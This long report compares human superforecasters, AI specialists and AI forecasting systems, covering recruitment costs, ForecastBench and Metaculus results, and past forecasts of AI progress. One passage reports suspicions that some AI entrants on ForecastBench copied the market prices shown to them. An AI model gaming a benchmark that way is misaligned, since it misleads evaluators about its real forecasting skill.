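Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, reports a similar advantage on later questions. In *Superforecasters*, a paper published by the company, Karvetski (2021) compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 members of its public site on 108 questions over six years. Karvetski compared only forecasts made on the same question on the same day, so that neither side had later news. The average individual score was 0.166 for superforecasters and 0.259 for the public. Combining each side's forecasts lowered the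 scores to 0.146 and 0.195, which removed almost half of the gap.

Karvetski's paper is weaker evidence than the ACE comparison. The company has an obvious interest in the result. The public site is open to anyone, and its typical member forecast fewer than three of the 108 questions, which doesn't suggest much effort. But the paper covers the years after ACE ended, and the advantage was still there.

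### Whether finding them is worth the effort

Atanasov and his colleagues ask whether finding elite forecasters is worth the effort, since it took thousands of people, hundreds of questions and several years. They answer that the gain in accuracy is large and holds up however the forecasts are collected, but they don't estimate what that gain is worth in money.

The gift certificates give a rough idea of the cost of finding superforecasters. If 2,000 people each earned $250 in a season, the total would be $500,000. The top 2% would be 40 people, so each superforecaster found would cost $12,500, before the cost of writing and resolving more than 100 questions (author's calculation). LEAP could pay a superforecaster for more than twelve years with $12,500.

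Few funders would need to spend this $500,000, since the US government has already paid for the search. Anyone can now hire from the pool that ACE and Good Judgment's public site produced, as LEAP did. A new tournament makes sense only for a funder who wants people the existing pool lacks, such as AI engineers who are also proven forecasters. Even then, the volunteers' forecasts would have some value, so only part of the $500,000 should count as a recruitment cost.

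Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. According to a superforecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future, it takes around 100 separate questions to distinguish skill from luck reliably. At its pace so far, LEAP would need more than two years to ask that many (author's calculation), and some of the answers are not due until 2030 or 2040.

### Cheaper ways to find good forecasters

Organisers can learn something from far fewer questions if they don't insist on finding the top 2%. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, studied 515 ACE forecasters who had worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves, averaging about 21 questions each, and found a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on one half and accuracy on the other. They then tested how well other measures, taken on one half or before the forecasting began, predicted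 accuracy on the other half.

| What the organiser knows about a forecaster | Correlation with accuracy on other questions |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy on past questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Tendency to change forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Frequency of updating | 0.32 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 |
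| Holding an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself an expert on the question | 0.00 |

The table omits the signs of the correlations, but in every row with a sizeable correlation, people with more of the listed quality tended to forecast more accurately. Closeness to the crowd is the most useful of these measures for a funder who wants to choose forecasters quickly, because it can be calculated before any question resolves. The organiser averages everyone's forecasts and scores each person by the squared distance from that average, as if the average were the outcome. This works because the average is usually a fairly good forecast, so people who come close to it without seeing it are probably reasoning well.

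Scoring forecasters by how close they are to the crowd is riskier for questions about AI. If the whole crowd underestimates how fast AI will improve, this method gives the best scores to people who share the mistake and the worst to the few who forecast correctly. A funder could use these scores to drop careless forecasters early on, but should be slow to drop someone who disagrees with the crowd and gives good written reasons.

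Reasoning tests are cheap too. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that two free tests, one of numeracy and one of the habit of checking intuitive answers, predicted accuracy as well as a set that included commercial tests. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle and colleagues, 2024) presents short tests in which each question depends on the person's earlier answers. In a second dataset, scores on these tests were strongly related to how well people later forecast.

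The most promising shortcut is the one-hour Forecasting Proficiency Test, which combines reasoning tasks with forecasts of real events. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test explains 75% of the differences in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. Some of the tasks measure whether people consider how common something is in general, and whether they correctly adjust a probability for new evidence. These abilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. For the real events, each person gives five ascending estimates of a future quantity, much like LEAP's low, middle and high ones (Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*).

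The top 20% of those tested forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. If that holds in other groups, a funder could find 28 such people by testing 140. At $25 each for the hour, the tests would cost $3,500 in total, less than a third of what ACE's gift certificates cost per superforecaster (author's calculation).

The test looks almost too cheap, and it has weaknesses. According to the newsletter, an earlier version explained a little over 60% of the differences between forecasters and was better at identifying the worst than the best. Without the real forecasts, which take a month or more to resolve, the reasoning tasks explained only about 40%. A third of the superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile, so a funder who hired only from the top quarter would have turned them away. The test seems best suited to narrowing down a long list of applicants, whose first few months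 of work would then show whom to keep.

RAND starts paying forecasters only once it has evidence that they are good, so it does no testing. Most of its professionals build up their records as volunteers on its own site, and the few others have done well on similar sites. A practitioner panel could similarly pay many people a small fee for a year, then offer the most accurate a larger one.

### Superforecasters against specialists

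None of this shows that superforecasters are more accurate than people who know the subject. That claim rests heavily on a comparison with US intelligence analysts. Karvetski repeats the usual version, that superforecasters were over 30% more accurate than analysts who forecast the same events with access to classified information. The figure became public through a leak to a newspaper columnist in 2013, and much of the underlying data is still secret.

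Tetlock has described the result more carefully, and his version differs from the one usually quoted. In a seminar that Kokotajlo quotes, he said that the Good Judgment Project had beaten a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25% or 30%. This compares a market price with a forecast that the project produced using its own methods of combining opinions. Tetlock added that superforecasters beat the project's own prediction market by about the same margin. If so, the analysts' market was probably about as accurate as a market of ordinary volunteers, even though the analysts had access to secrets.

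A market's trading rules also affect its accuracy. In ACE's third season, the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 volunteers to two markets. In one, people traded with each other. In the other, they traded with an automated dealer that always quoted a price, and this market's scores were 14% better. The difference was largest on questions that attracted few traders. A classified market can admit only people with security clearance, so it probably had few traders too.

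The analysts also weren't necessarily specialists in what they forecast. Intelligence analysts tend to work on one region or topic, while the questions covered the whole world. An expert on the Horn of Africa is an amateur at forecasting the rouble. Analysts could choose their questions, but outsiders don't know how many kept to their own field. They may also have trusted secret information too much because it was secret.

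Other research gives better reasons to doubt that expertise is enough. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study of clinical trials in which doctors who had worked on a trial were no better than outside observers at predicting whether the treatment would succeed. In the same study, researchers with more influential publications were no more accurate than the rest, though a similar study found a slight advantage for them. Tetlock's earlier work found that the most sought-after political experts tended to be more overconfident. These findings count against choosing people by citations or magazine lists, as LEAP does, but they don't show that knowledge is unimportant. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), the best ACE forecasters knew more about politics than the others. They also followed the news constantly. In AI, however, much of what matters happens inside companies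 and never reaches the news.

A fairer test asks superforecasters and specialists the same questions in the same format. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2022 with 169 people. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, including some about AI. If two groups forecast equally well, a funder who only wants accurate numbers should hire the cheaper one.

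### Questions about the distant future

ACE's questions resolved within months, whereas funders often want to know about 2035 or 2040. Tetlock's study of political experts found that those who did well on short-range questions also tended to do well on longer-range ones, with correlations of 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. But the experts' overall accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, so even the best of them may do little better than guessing at that range.

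In the Federation of American Scientists' interview *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, Schoenegger said that nobody yet knows whether 18 months of good forecasts predict better-than-average forecasts over the next 40 years. A funder can therefore rely on track records with some confidence for questions that resolve within about a year. For a question about 2040, a superforecaster's good habits probably still help, but a good track record is no longer proof that they do.

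## The case for buying fewer human forecasts

A panel has to pay its practitioners and superforecasters in every round, and a funder could pay far fewer of either. Some people would cut this spending because AI forecasters now come close to the best human forecasters on many kinds of question and cost a few dollars. Others would cut it because they think forecasts seldom change what anyone does, whether people or AI make them. A funder can accept either argument without the other, and senior practitioners would do different work depending on which one it accepts.

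### What an AI forecast costs

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose AI model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, plus a program that guides it through a long research process. The program prompts the model, gives it tools and controls when it hands part of the work to helper models.

The blogger Scott Alexander tried an AI forecasting system in July 2026 for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some philanthropists had started a project to end the common cold and similar infections, and he asked for the chance that the US rate of these infections would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cited 212 sources, charged $8 and gave 7%. Another company's system, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. All three forecasts could be wrong, and nobody will know before 2040. But someone who would have trusted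 the superforecaster's estimate had little reason to pay more for it than for FutureSearch's.

Estimates of the money and time a human team needs to forecast one question vary widely. Alexander first gave tens of thousands of dollars and weeks of work. In November, Astral Codex Ten gave thousands of dollars and weeks. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* gave more than $10,000 and a week. These prices are for a team that researches one client's question from scratch. A standing panel costs much less per question, as LEAP's second round shows.

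| Who forecasts | Cost per question | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioned superforecaster team | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | A week or more |
| LEAP's 277 practitioners | About $9,200 | A four-week round |
| LEAP's 58 superforecasters | About $970 | A four-week round |
| One AI forecaster | $8 | Five minutes |

So the saving is smaller than Alexander's comparison suggests if the funder already has a panel, but it is still more than a hundredfold against LEAP's superforecasters (author's calculation). The speed may matter as much. A funder can ask again the morning after a new model comes out, without waiting for the next round. The superforecaster behind Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) estimates that an AI model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. (The writer works with Preseen, so this is not a neutral opinion.)

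The $8 doesn't cover writing a precise question or, if the funder wants to know how good the forecasts are, resolving it later. But the funder doesn't have to recruit anyone, and nobody drops out.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, also runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. The institute generates the test's "dataset" questions automatically from published series such as share prices and economic statistics. It takes the "market" questions, which more often concern one-off events, from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including RAND's. Superforecasters took the test once, in 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty before comparing them.

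*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on this test. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same result for several systems, the best of which came from the company Cassi AI. For each system, the institute calculated a p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for three entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. These results are therefore consistent with equal accuracy, but those for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries are also consistent with a modest human lead.

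Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute gives this more weight than results on dataset questions, where a computer has an obvious advantage. Seventeen entries were ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions in preliminary results.

Good Judgment, which has money at stake, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*. Its most basic complaint is that AI systems improve every month while the human score dates from 2024. The institute concedes that its statistical adjustment gets less reliable over time, and it planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

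Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise. That is a fair description of how the company works, but it is harder to tell how much the difference reduced their accuracy. In ACE's final season, superforecasters who traded separately in a market did not do significantly worse than those in teams.

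The third objection is that the questions differ from those Good Judgment's clients tend to ask, which concern new situations with little data. Even some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered mostly by looking up a database. Superforecasters who answered LEAP's questions about ForecastBench had similar doubts, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Some added that if the institute tests several AI systems every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Even so, the superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would pass the benchmark by 2028, two years before the median practitioner's date.

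Finally, Good Judgment suspects some systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the site as of 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the market price, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close.

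Given Dominus's result, Cassi's system no longer looks much worse than people, but both look less impressive. If an active market exists, a funder can read its price for free. But most questions a funder would commission have no market, so neither the system nor the superforecasters would have a market price to use. That makes ForecastBench's market questions a poor guide to how well either would do.

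Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI forecaster relied heavily on market prices and did no better than the market. The superforecasters beat the market, and before the September 2025 cut they stayed at 100% for a cut while the market was in the low 90s. That advantage was small, since a 92% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, against 0 for a 100% forecast (author's calculation).

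### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus avoids two of these problems by recruiting new people. Each season, it pays ten professionals, called Pros, to answer some of the same questions as bots, which are AI systems built by outside developers and by Metaculus itself. It hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using the other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two teams question by question. The table gives the bots' average points per question, and a negative number means that the Pros did better.

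| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The points are based on the logarithm of the probability each side gave to the outcome. A gap of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the right answer 70% and 85%. With a gap of 0.26, the Pros' 85% becomes 70.2% (author's calculations).

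A hundred questions can't separate the Pros from the bots when the two teams are as close as they were in spring and summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the Pros' summer lead, which means that two equally good teams would usually finish further apart. For spring, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.247 and a range of plausible true gaps from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. In April–June 2025 the gap was wide enough for 93 questions to show that the Pros were better, and Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001 for their lead.

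In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that ordinary models with a standard prompt would pass the Pros by mid-2027. Metaculus has also estimated that a good research program is equivalent to about nine months of progress in the underlying models, so specialised systems would pass the Pros around autumn 2026. The contest results roughly match that estimate.

The choice of bot matters more than averages show. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far behind the Pros. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 and larger teams did worse. A funder therefore has to select AI forecasters by their records, as with human forecasters. Buying two or three good ones looks worthwhile, and the extra cost is trivial.

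The best people also still outscore the best individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot, and in summer four did.

The Spring results also gave some support to Good Judgment's complaint about questions. Metaculus found that the bot team beat the Pros by 3.47 points on continuous numeric questions, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus advises against reading much into this because there were only 21 numeric questions and 9 multiple-choice ones.

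The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest that anyone can enter. Forecasters score higher the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, so the cup rewards the updating that ForecastBench leaves out. People took the top two places in the spring cup, and Preseen's bot came third. In early July, Metaculus's users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. On 5 September a bot won it, and other bots came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

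One cup is weak evidence about who forecasts best. It has about fifty questions, and Preseen did well in the spring cup but was in 40th place partway through the summer one. The people who enter also aren't necessarily the best forecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple Metaculus bot came 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring cup, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

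Together, the contests are strong evidence that a good AI forecaster is about as accurate as a paid professional on general questions that resolve within a few months. There seems to be little reason for a funder to pay a panel to answer those questions.

### Where AI forecasters are weaker

A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first, such as how far behind Chinese AI companies would be in 2028 if the US banned all chip exports to them. Someone choosing between policies needs this kind of answer more than a plain prediction. When Coefficient Giving invited proposals on AI forecasting, it noted that most people could do nothing different on learning that a candidate's chance of winning had risen from 45% to 60%, and that conditional forecasts would often be more useful.

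AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, people at the institute still thought in November 2026 that AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and expected gradual improvement. They were building a benchmark that should provide firmer evidence within months.

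Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead about cause and effect. Suppose a forecaster says that serious AI accidents are more likely in 2028 if Congress passes a safety law in 2027. The law might not cause any accidents, because Congress may be more likely to act after a bad year, and one bad year may lead to another. To find the law's effect, one would have to compare futures that are alike in everything else. Ten yes-or-no background facts produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel to forecast. An AI forecaster could forecast them all for about $8,200 at $8 each, less than LEAP paid its practitioners for one question (author's calculation). At least one company already offers something similar, but no study has tested how well it works.

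Nobody has properly tested AI forecasters on questions that take years to resolve, and they, like people, have tended to underestimate AI progress. ForecastBench is therefore much less reassuring for a funder with questions about AI in 2035 than for one with questions about next spring.

Senior practitioners would then stop giving routine probabilities and do what the AI forecaster can't. They know about unpublished results, though many can't discuss them. They can also say which conditional questions are worth asking and point out problems in the AI's explanation, such as its reliance on a benchmark that is about to be replaced. Putting five questions to ten AI forecasters at $8 per forecast would cost $400. Having ten practitioners review the answers at LEAP's fee would add $1,667, and the total would be less than 5% of what LEAP owed its practitioners for its second round (author's calculation).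 It is unclear whether the review would improve the forecasts, because the contests set people against AI systems instead of having them work together.

A funder who wants to know what practitioners *believe* would still have to ask them.

### Whether forecasts change decisions

Alexander also asked the two AI systems about a treaty in which the US and China would slow down AI and use cryptography to verify each other's data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander's own movement was putting money and energy into getting such a treaty. Alexander admires these systems but did not give up on the treaty when they first produced a forecast that got in the way, reasoning that the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved themselves. This may well be right, but a funder can say the same of almost any unwelcome forecast about AI.

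Critics in the Effective Altruism movement, whose donors have paid for much of the recent work, make the broader complaint that forecasting is a tool without a clear use. At least one of them used to top the rankings on a popular forecasting site. They argue that after nearly $100 million in funding, someone should be able to point to decisions that forecasts improved, just as animal-welfare donors can count hens freed from cages and malaria donors can count lives saved. They also think that if the forecasts were valuable, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions, but much of it has gone to platforms and tools. They think people keep funding forecasting partly because it is fun and feels useful.

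The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replies that much of the institute's influence is confidential. The chief executive says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards they need as their models become more capable, advised senior US national security officials, and presented research to agencies such as the Congressional Budget Office. The chief executive also argues that it would be fairer to compare the institute with think tanks and research groups such as Epoch AI, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure.

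In one public example, forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament expected AI systems to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks explained little of why people disagreed about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy later cited the tournament when it invited proposals for better benchmarks, and its staff told the institute that the results had played a part in the decision.

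This is the kind of evidence the critics ask for, but it is a single case, and the link depends on what the funder's staff said. The confidential cases may be stronger, but outsiders can't check them, and a critic can reasonably answer that the companies would have written much the same policies anyway. Citations in newspapers and official reports are evidence that people read the forecasts, but not that anyone acted differently because of them. The institute's chief executive admits real uncertainty about whether the work will have enough impact to justify itself, and says it has so far fallen well short of early hopes.

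People also disagree about how much money is involved. Critics speak of tens of millions of dollars a year. By one count, grants from Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund totaled $15.9 million in 2025. That total excludes other donors and any forecasting grants the foundation made under other headings, but is still about thirty times LEAP's main yearly grant (author's calculation).

The fund closed on 30 March 2026, but Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for the transition to advanced AI. EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, has since set up a Transformative AI Fund that lists forecasting among the fields it supports. Forecasting now competes directly with AI safety and policy work for funding, so anyone proposing a new panel has to show that it would help more than funding another researcher would.

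Many of LEAP's questions seem unlikely to change a funder's plans. Practitioners and superforecasters differed by only one percentage point on AI's share of US electricity in 2030, and few grantmakers would plan differently for one answer than for the other. Before commissioning a forecast, a funder can write down which answers would change its plans. If none would, the forecast isn't worth buying at any price, and the funder doesn't need to estimate its value.

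Cheap AI forecasts weaken the critics' argument but don't refute it. Suppose that one forecast in a hundred changes a decision. LEAP's practitioners cost $9,200 per question, so each changed decision would cost $920,000. With AI forecasts at $8 each, it would cost $800, plus the time people spend reading the other 99 (author's illustration). Metaculus now has an AI forecasting tool called Autocast. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania tried it on the probability of a US–China war and on whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Anyone can now get forecasts on such questions, but it is far from clear what most people would do with them.

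If the critics are right, senior practitioners should spend less time forecasting and more time with the people who make the decisions. Before a foundation awards grants, a practitioner could tell its staff which technical uncertainties affect their choices and what evidence would settle them. A four-hour meeting would cost about $900 at LEAP's hourly rate, so the practitioners' fees for one forecasting round would pay for about 50 meetings, or seven with a laboratory researcher whose time is worth $1,500 an hour (author's calculations).

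## Who has predicted AI progress more accurately

In the few tests of who predicts AI progress more accurately, specialists were usually less wrong than superforecasters, but the evidence for this is weaker than the number of questions suggests. In most of these tests, every group expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters beat much larger crowds on world politics, and good AI systems now match paid professional forecasters on mixed topics, but neither result shows who is more accurate about AI progress.

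### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 172 questions about threats to humanity. The forecasters were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate. By September 2025, 38 questions had resolved, including four about AI's results on tests. Three of these were about MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

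The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold standard | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists gave these results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but neither group did well. If each result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the specialists' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 (author's calculation).

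Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant.

The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The specialists therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI specialists may have known something useful, or specialists may expect more from the technology they study. With only four AI questions, a funder can't tell which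 explanation is right.

Two rules that need no forecaster, one assuming that nothing will change and the other extending the recent trend, also beat the typical individual in either group. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The no-change rule would have done very badly on AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). Extending the trend costs nothing, so anyone selling forecasts of AI progress should have to show that theirs are better.

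### Older records

Machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underpredicted the scores the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead says that experts underpredicted progress even more than the forecasters did. The two accounts probably describe different years, since the first says that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. If so, the ranking of the two groups changed within about a year.

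Practitioners' accuracy has also varied between surveys. In 2016, Katja Grace's first survey asked 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers after ChatGPT came out and judged them, taken together, to be "just right". The next survey, in mid-2022, did much worse. Researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering easily searchable questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

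An older analysis on Open Philanthropy's website, which gives its author's personal views, examined a Metaculus tournament that paid forecasters for accuracy. They underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The claim that everyone underestimates AI progress is therefore too broad.

### A group that got the benchmarks right

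Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 421 took part. Epoch AI later analysed their answers. Of the 73% of participants who claimed professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of all participants thought that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

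| Question | Latest value when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
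| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for a clear miss on Cybench. Many respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. These ranges contained it about 81% of the time (author's calculation) on the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time on revenue.

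Revenue is the most instructive forecasting error, because extending the trend wouldn't have prevented it. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, but many respondents assumed it would double or triple in a year, so even with the right starting figure they would have forecast $19 billion at most.

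The same people overestimated public concern about AI threefold. They were also mediocre at forecasting OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the rating would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three rose. Their average Brier score on these three questions was 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% on each (author's calculation).

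Some of the apparent skill came from answering later. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median made after it was about 10% too high. Two equally skilled groups could easily look very different in accuracy if one answered a month after the other.

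Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate at predicting the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.39). The leaderboard also doesn't show that one kind of forecaster does best. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top finisher in forecasting contests, came 14th. AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that expects very fast progress, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that members of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. But it named only staff who agreed to be named, and anyone who did badly had less reason to agree.

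### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP is well suited to comparing the groups because practitioners, superforecasters and the public answer identical questions in the same weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute appears not to have published scores for them yet, but AI progress has already passed several forecasts. The most useful check is by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared five forecasts with what had happened by October.

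| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most people lower | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, average well below | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
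| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The ranking was the same in 2022. This conclusion favors Todd's own view, argued in early 2025, that AI might match humans by 2030, but the dates and scores are easy to check.

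FrontierMath allows a comparison with the AI Digest survey, whose respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. More than six months after the survey, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. So the typical LEAP member, with more recent information, forecast a lower score for a later date than the survey's mostly junior enthusiasts had. This may be partly because the survey quoted OpenAI's figure for o3, about 24%, while LEAP relies on Epoch AI's tests, which gave about 19%. Even so, the panel's greater seniority does not seem to have helped on this question.

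Superforecasters predicted more accurately than practitioners on one LEAP question, about when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench. Both groups predicted too late a date, but the practitioners' date was two years later than the superforecasters'. Superforecasters know more about forecasting than most computer scientists, so this may be another case in which the people closest to a subject were more accurate.

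LEAP's broader answers have moved in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that both practitioners and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between June 2025 and May 2026. One upward revision proves little, but if a panel keeps revising upwards, its members could have predicted the revisions and should have made them sooner.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

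In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In November, an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Several groups had made numerical forecasts of such events.

| Who forecast, and when | What they were asked | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1,000 published AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI will solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median 2054 |
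| LEAP's practitioners, August–September 2025 | Whether AI will solve one, or substantially help, by 2040 | Median 60% |
| Metaculus users, November 2025 | Whether AI will solve the next one to fall | 38% |
| Manifold users, May 2026 | Whether AI will solve one by the end of 2027 | 27% |
| Metaculus users, June 2026 | When AI, working alone, will solve one and a journal will publish the proof | Median December 2035 |
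| Leading human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | Whether AI will solve one in 2026 | 5% |

The first figure comes from Todd and the last from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The researchers' median was about 28 years too late. Todd estimated a 7% chance by December 2027. In LEAP's second round, one respondent called the Riemann hypothesis well suited to AI, while a mathematician doubted that current AI had the necessary creativity. The respondent has turned out to be right and the mathematician has not.

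Ranking the forecasters by their answers is risky because they answered different questions. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result, so it can stay open long after the mathematics is done. It also had only 17 forecasters in June. The 38% comes from *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a 2020 question that 230 people answered. It is the chance that AI will solve the next problem before people do, whatever the year. Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* has one date in its title and another in its closing rule, and users asked how much human help the rules would allow.

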